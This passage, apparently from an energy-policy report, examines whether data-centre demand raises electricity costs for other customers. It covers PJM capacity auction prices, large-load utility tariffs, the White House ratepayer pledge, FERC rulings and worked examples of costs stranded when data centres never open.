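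A capacity auction usually pays every successful plant the same price, set by the most expensive capacity needed. When data centres raise demand, customers therefore pay more for existing plants as well as for new ones. Moody's US$25–30 billion covers only the new plants, so the higher payments to existing plants are additional.

### PJM's capacity auctions

The table shows PJM's last five auctions, from its *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026). Prices are per megawatt of dependable capacity per day, and each year starts in June.

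| Year of supply | Price per megawatt-day | Total cost | Reserve margin | Target margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024/25 | US$28.92 | US$2.2 billion | 20.4% | 17.7% |
| 2025/26 | US$269.92 | US$14.7 billion | 18.5% | 17.8% |
| 2026/27 | US$329.17 | US$16.1 billion | 18.9% | 18.6% |
| 2027/28 | US$333.44 | US$16.4 billion | 14.9% | 20.0% |
| 2028/29 | US$325.00 | US$16.4 billion | 14.7% | 20.0% |

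For a household that needs 2 kilowatts of capacity, the cost would rise from US$21 a year at the 2024/25 price to US$237 at the latest price. Not everyone pays the full increase, because some suppliers own plants or have long-term contracts at other prices. PJM therefore cautions that the US$16.4 billion isn't the total cost to customers.

A temporary cap held the latest price at US$325. In PJM's simulation without the cap, the price was about US$555 in most of its territory and US$777 around Chicago, and the total cost was US$29.7 billion. According to Power Magazine, the cap also covers the auction for 2029/30, so the price could jump again after that. PJM warns that a cap can discourage investment in new plants.

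So far the high prices have brought in very little new capacity. New plants and upgrades supplied 525 MW of the 138,318 MW that PJM bought in July 2026, or 0.4%. *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (State of New Jersey, 2026) attributes investors' reluctance to uncertainty about data-centre growth and about changes to the market's rules. The shortage of turbines will make it even harder to add capacity.

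Monitoring Analytics, PJM's independent market monitor, estimates the data centres' share by comparing each auction's cost with what it would have been without them. Utility Dive's *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs* (2026) puts that share at US$6.3 billion, or 38%, of the latest auction's US$16.4 billion cost, which means data centres raised the cost by about 62%. Over the last four auctions they added US$29.4 billion, or 46% of the total.

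US$6.3 billion is about US$95 a year for each of PJM's 66 million residents, though businesses and the data centres pay part of it. Most of the cost comes from forecast demand. In the December 2025 auction, the monitor attributed US$6.5 billion in costs to data centres, of which US$6.2 billion was for ones not yet built, Utility Dive reported.

SemiAnalysis puts more of the blame on PJM. *Full of Cold Air* (Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) estimates that errors in PJM's model of how much capacity it needs cost residents US$12 billion between 2025 and 2027. It also criticises the auction's design. Spencer and Singh partly support this view, pointing to long waits to connect new plants and a rule change that reduced how much capacity some gas plants could sell. The monitor itself found that PJM introduced its new design before testing it fully.

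These explanations are compatible, because a badly designed auction can turn a moderate increase in demand into a very large increase in price. If so, the monitor's 38% measures what data centres added under PJM's current rules, and the same data centres might have cost other customers much less under better rules.

### Large-load tariffs

Utilities' main protection against these costs is the large-load tariff, a set of special terms for very large customers. Lindemann and Haynes report in *U.S. Data Center Gold Rush Drives Surge in New Utility Tariffs* that by the end of March 2026, regulators had approved 51 such tariffs and related rules and were considering another 26, together covering utilities in 36 states. Regulators approved 29 of the tariffs in 2025 alone, about twice as many as in the previous seven years.

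Researchers at the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the Brattle Group, a consultancy, examined 55 tariffs and found several common terms, Utility Dive reported:

- **Minimum bill:** the customer pays for a set share of its contracted power even if it uses less.
- **Minimum term:** the contract lasts a set number of years, averaging 12 in tariffs proposed since 2025, compared with five before that.
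- **Collateral:** the customer provides cash or a guarantee that the utility can keep if it doesn't pay.
- **Exit fee:** the customer pays to leave early.

AEP Ohio requires data centres to pay for at least 85% of their contracted demand, according to NC Clean Energy Technology Center's *DELTa Tariff Characteristics and Trends Across the US* (2026). A data centre with a 1 GW contract that draws only 300 MW still pays for 850 MW. The contract lasts 12 years, including four for the customer to build up to full use. A customer can leave after the fifth year if it pays three years of minimum charges, according to NC Clean Energy Technology Center's *Emerging Trends in Data Center Tariff Presentation* (2025).

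But AEP Ohio delivers electricity and doesn't run power plants. Its minimum bill protects other customers from paying for unused lines and substations, but can't stop data centres from raising the price in PJM's capacity auction. The same is true of other utilities that buy their capacity in the market.

Most tariffs also apply only to new or expanding customers. About two-thirds of the tariffs approved in 2025 have a minimum threshold of 50–150 MW, so a smaller data centre may pay ordinary rates. Only some tariffs include a "hold harmless" clause, which requires the customer to pay the difference if its bills don't cover the cost of serving it.

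Some states are setting rules for all their utilities. Pennsylvania's regulator has proposed a model tariff with a minimum bill of 80% and a yearly contribution to a fund for customers who struggle to pay. Texas passed a law in 2025 on sharing transmission costs and making forecasts more credible. California's regulator has until January 2027 to report whether data centres shift costs to others. Spencer and Singh find that few states legally require data centres to cover their full costs. Georgia legislators dropped a bill that would have banned utilities from passing those costs to other customers, and chose more flexible protections.

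### The White House pledge and federal rules

In March 2026 Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed the White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026). The companies agreed to "build, bring, or buy" enough new generation for their data centres and to pay for the grid upgrades the centres need. They also agreed to negotiate separate rates with utilities and to pay for the plants and lines built for them, whether or not they use the electricity.

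If the companies that signed the Ratepayer Protection Pledge kept every promise in it, other customers would pay almost nothing towards Moody's US$110 billion. But Spencer and Singh describe the pledge as voluntary and non-binding. Companies that mainly rent data centres to others sign many of the contracts with utilities, but none of them is among the seven signatories named in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances Energy Affordability with the Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026).

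Joseph Bowring, the president of Monitoring Analytics, told Utility Dive that companies can't keep the pledge in PJM under its current rules. A data centre that pays its full capacity bill still raises the price for everyone else. Bowring wants data centres to contract for their own plants. For those that can't, PJM would hold a separate auction with 15-year contracts, so that their demand wouldn't affect other customers' prices.

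After the July auction left it 6.8 GW short, PJM proposed a similar but narrower measure, a one-time "backstop" purchase of extra capacity. PJM told the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) that the purchase's success depended on states protecting their retail customers from cost shifts (Howland, 2026, *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall*). FERC regulates wholesale electricity markets and interstate transmission, while states regulate retail rates.

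FERC approved only part of the plan because of concerns about who would pay, and PJM postponed the purchase (Howland, *FERC chair slams PJM ‘mess’*, 2026). The Department of Energy sided with FERC and urged PJM to make large users pay for the new generation they need (*Energy Department Supports FERC’s Call for PJM to Protect Ratepayers*, 2026).

In October FERC also rejected most of a separate PJM plan to cut power to large customers that didn't bring matching generation, finding that it intruded on the states' authority and appeared discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*). This division of powers makes cost-shifting hard to prevent. A state can decide how its utilities divide their costs but can't change PJM's auction rules, and PJM needs the states' help to charge the right retail customers.

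FERC is trying to close a similar gap for transmission. In June 2026 it ordered all six grid operators under its authority to defend or change their rules for large customers, White & Case reported. FERC's *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026) asks PJM to consider standard agreements that would make customers pay for the grid upgrades they cause. It cites a forecast in which data centres account for 30 GW of the 32 GW growth in PJM's peak demand from 2024 to 2030.

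On-site plants can also shift costs to other customers. A data centre with its own plant may pay grid charges only on the power it uses beyond what the plant generates, even though the grid has to be ready to supply it when the plant breaks down. In December 2025, FERC decided that PJM's rules for subtracting on-site generation were no longer fair when applied to large customers, according to Willkie's *FERC Greenlights PJM Co-Located Load Framework in Part* (2026). FERC commissioner Judy Chang is concerned that data centres taking little or no transmission service could leave other customers with more of the grid's costs, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Addresses Arguments on Rehearing and Requires Additional PJM Tariff Revisions* (2026). So data centres may not pay for everything they need from the grid, even though they pay US$15 billion for their own plants.

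### When new demand lowers bills

Data centres can also make electricity cheaper for everyone else. Spencer and Singh write that plants and grids usually account for 40–60% of an electricity system's costs, and that this portion barely changes with how much electricity customers use. A new customer who uses power day and night helps pay those costs.

A hypothetical utility has fixed costs of US$3 billion a year and sells 50 TWh, so each kilowatt-hour carries 6 cents of fixed costs. A data centre then adds 5 TWh of sales.

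- If existing plants can supply it, the fixed cost falls to 5.5 cents per kilowatt-hour, and a home using 10,500 kilowatt-hours saves US$57 a year.
- If the utility has to build, it needs about 875 MW of gas plant, including a 15% reserve. At US$2,910 per kilowatt, that costs US$2.5 billion, or about US$390 million a year before fuel. The fixed cost rises to 6.2 cents, and the home pays US$17 more.
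- If the utility builds the plant but charges the data centre the whole US$390 million, the home's share of the fixed costs doesn't change.

Other customers gain only if the data centre pays more towards fixed costs than it adds to them, which in this example means adding less than US$300 million a year. That would have been easier a few years ago, when gas plants were much cheaper.

In a study for the developer CloudHQ, Bertolacini and colleagues modelled a 100 MW data centre under a new tariff from Dominion, Virginia's largest utility. Over the life of the equipment, the data centre paid US$836 million and cost US$799 million to serve, so other customers gained US$37 million. They gained US$166 million if plants were cheaper, but lost US$92 million if plants were more expensive. The researchers assumed that Dominion had no spare capacity, which is a fairly demanding test. But they also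 assumed that 60% of the supply came from the PJM market and only 10% from new gas plants, a very different mix from the one Moody's expects.

The record up to 2024 mostly supports the optimists, but it is weak evidence about a period when the country needs 45 GW of new plants at today's prices. Spencer and Singh find that US states where electricity use grew faster generally didn't have larger price increases between 2019 and 2024. E3's *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (2026) finds no quantitative evidence that other customers have subsidised data centres in the past. However, much of the growth in electricity use came when grids had more spare capacity, and before PJM's high prices took effect in June 2025.

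Electricity customers in Texas may still fare well. The state has no capacity market, and in March 2026 traders were agreeing fairly flat prices for electricity to be delivered in northern Texas through to 2030. Spencer and Singh think the flat prices reflect rapid growth in solar, wind and batteries, and doubts that all the planned data centres will be built.

Data centre developers often reserve more capacity than they need. A utility that builds for the full reservation will have idle equipment to pay for, even if the data centre uses power steadily. Minimum bills therefore matter even when the data centre opens on time.

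### If the data centres never come

If a data centre closes or never opens, the fuel bill disappears but most other costs remain. In the yearly estimate above, gas is US$5.3 billion of the US$22.4 billion total, so about three-quarters of the cost would continue even if the plants stood idle.

Who pays for a plant's losses depends on who owns it. The owner of an on-site plant and its lenders bear the loss, though they may sell the generators while turbines are scarce. An independent company that built a plant for the wholesale market also loses money, but its customers may benefit as spare capacity pushes prices down. A regulated utility can usually keep charging its customers for the plant if regulators agreed that it was a sensible investment when it was built.

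In the earlier example, the utility would have an 875 MW plant and no data centre. Its other customers would owe US$390 million a year, or about US$82 per home, nearly five times as much as when the data centre shared the cost.

A minimum bill protects them only while the contract lasts. The next table shows how much of the cost of a US$2.5 billion plant would still be unpaid when the data centre's contract ended, assuming equal repayments over 30 years.

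| Length of contract | Example | Still unpaid |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | Entergy Louisiana's minimum | US$2.1 billion |
| 12 years | Average minimum in tariffs proposed since 2025 | US$1.5 billion |
| 17 years | Ameren Missouri's minimum, with the longest build-up period | US$1.1 billion |
| 20 years | El Paso Electric's proposed minimum | US$0.8 billion |

The utility could reduce these amounts by charging the data centre more in the early years. Bertolacini and colleagues calculate that revenue from a data centre can pay back an investment in about 13 years, roughly three years sooner than revenue from homes. At such rates, a 12-year contract would nearly cover the investment, while a five-year contract would leave most of it unpaid.

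Under Dominion's tariff, a data-centre company with a good credit rating must post collateral covering most of its expected first-year payments, and one with weaker credit may have to post more than a year's worth. This helps if a customer pays late, but it would cover only a small part of the cost of a plant that nobody uses. The utility would have to collect the rest through minimum bills or exit fees, which a bankrupt developer can't pay. AEP Ohio therefore requires a financial sponsor to sign the contract as well.

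Demand forecasts can change faster than utilities can build power plants. Jefferies analysts said that by November 2026, PJM's backstop purchase could be as small as 630 MW instead of 6,800 MW because utilities had cut their forecasts for large customers (Howland, 2026, *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks*). If PJM had bought the original amount on schedule, somebody would have had to pay for more than 6 GW that the new forecasts don't require. Morningstar DBRS, a credit-rating agency, warned in July that local opposition was already leading developers to cancel major projects.

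Other customers may eventually need the plants. The Climate Leadership Council's *Alarm check* (2026) projects that homes, businesses, factories and electric vehicles will add 1,559 TWh to US demand between 2022 and 2050, twice as much as it projects for data centres. At an even pace that is about 56 TWh a year, which would match the 202 TWh of data-centre growth in the IEA's forecast in less than four years. A plant near a growing city would probably find new customers within that time. One built beside a cancelled data centre in a rural county might need a new transmission line first, and local customers would probably have to help pay for that too.
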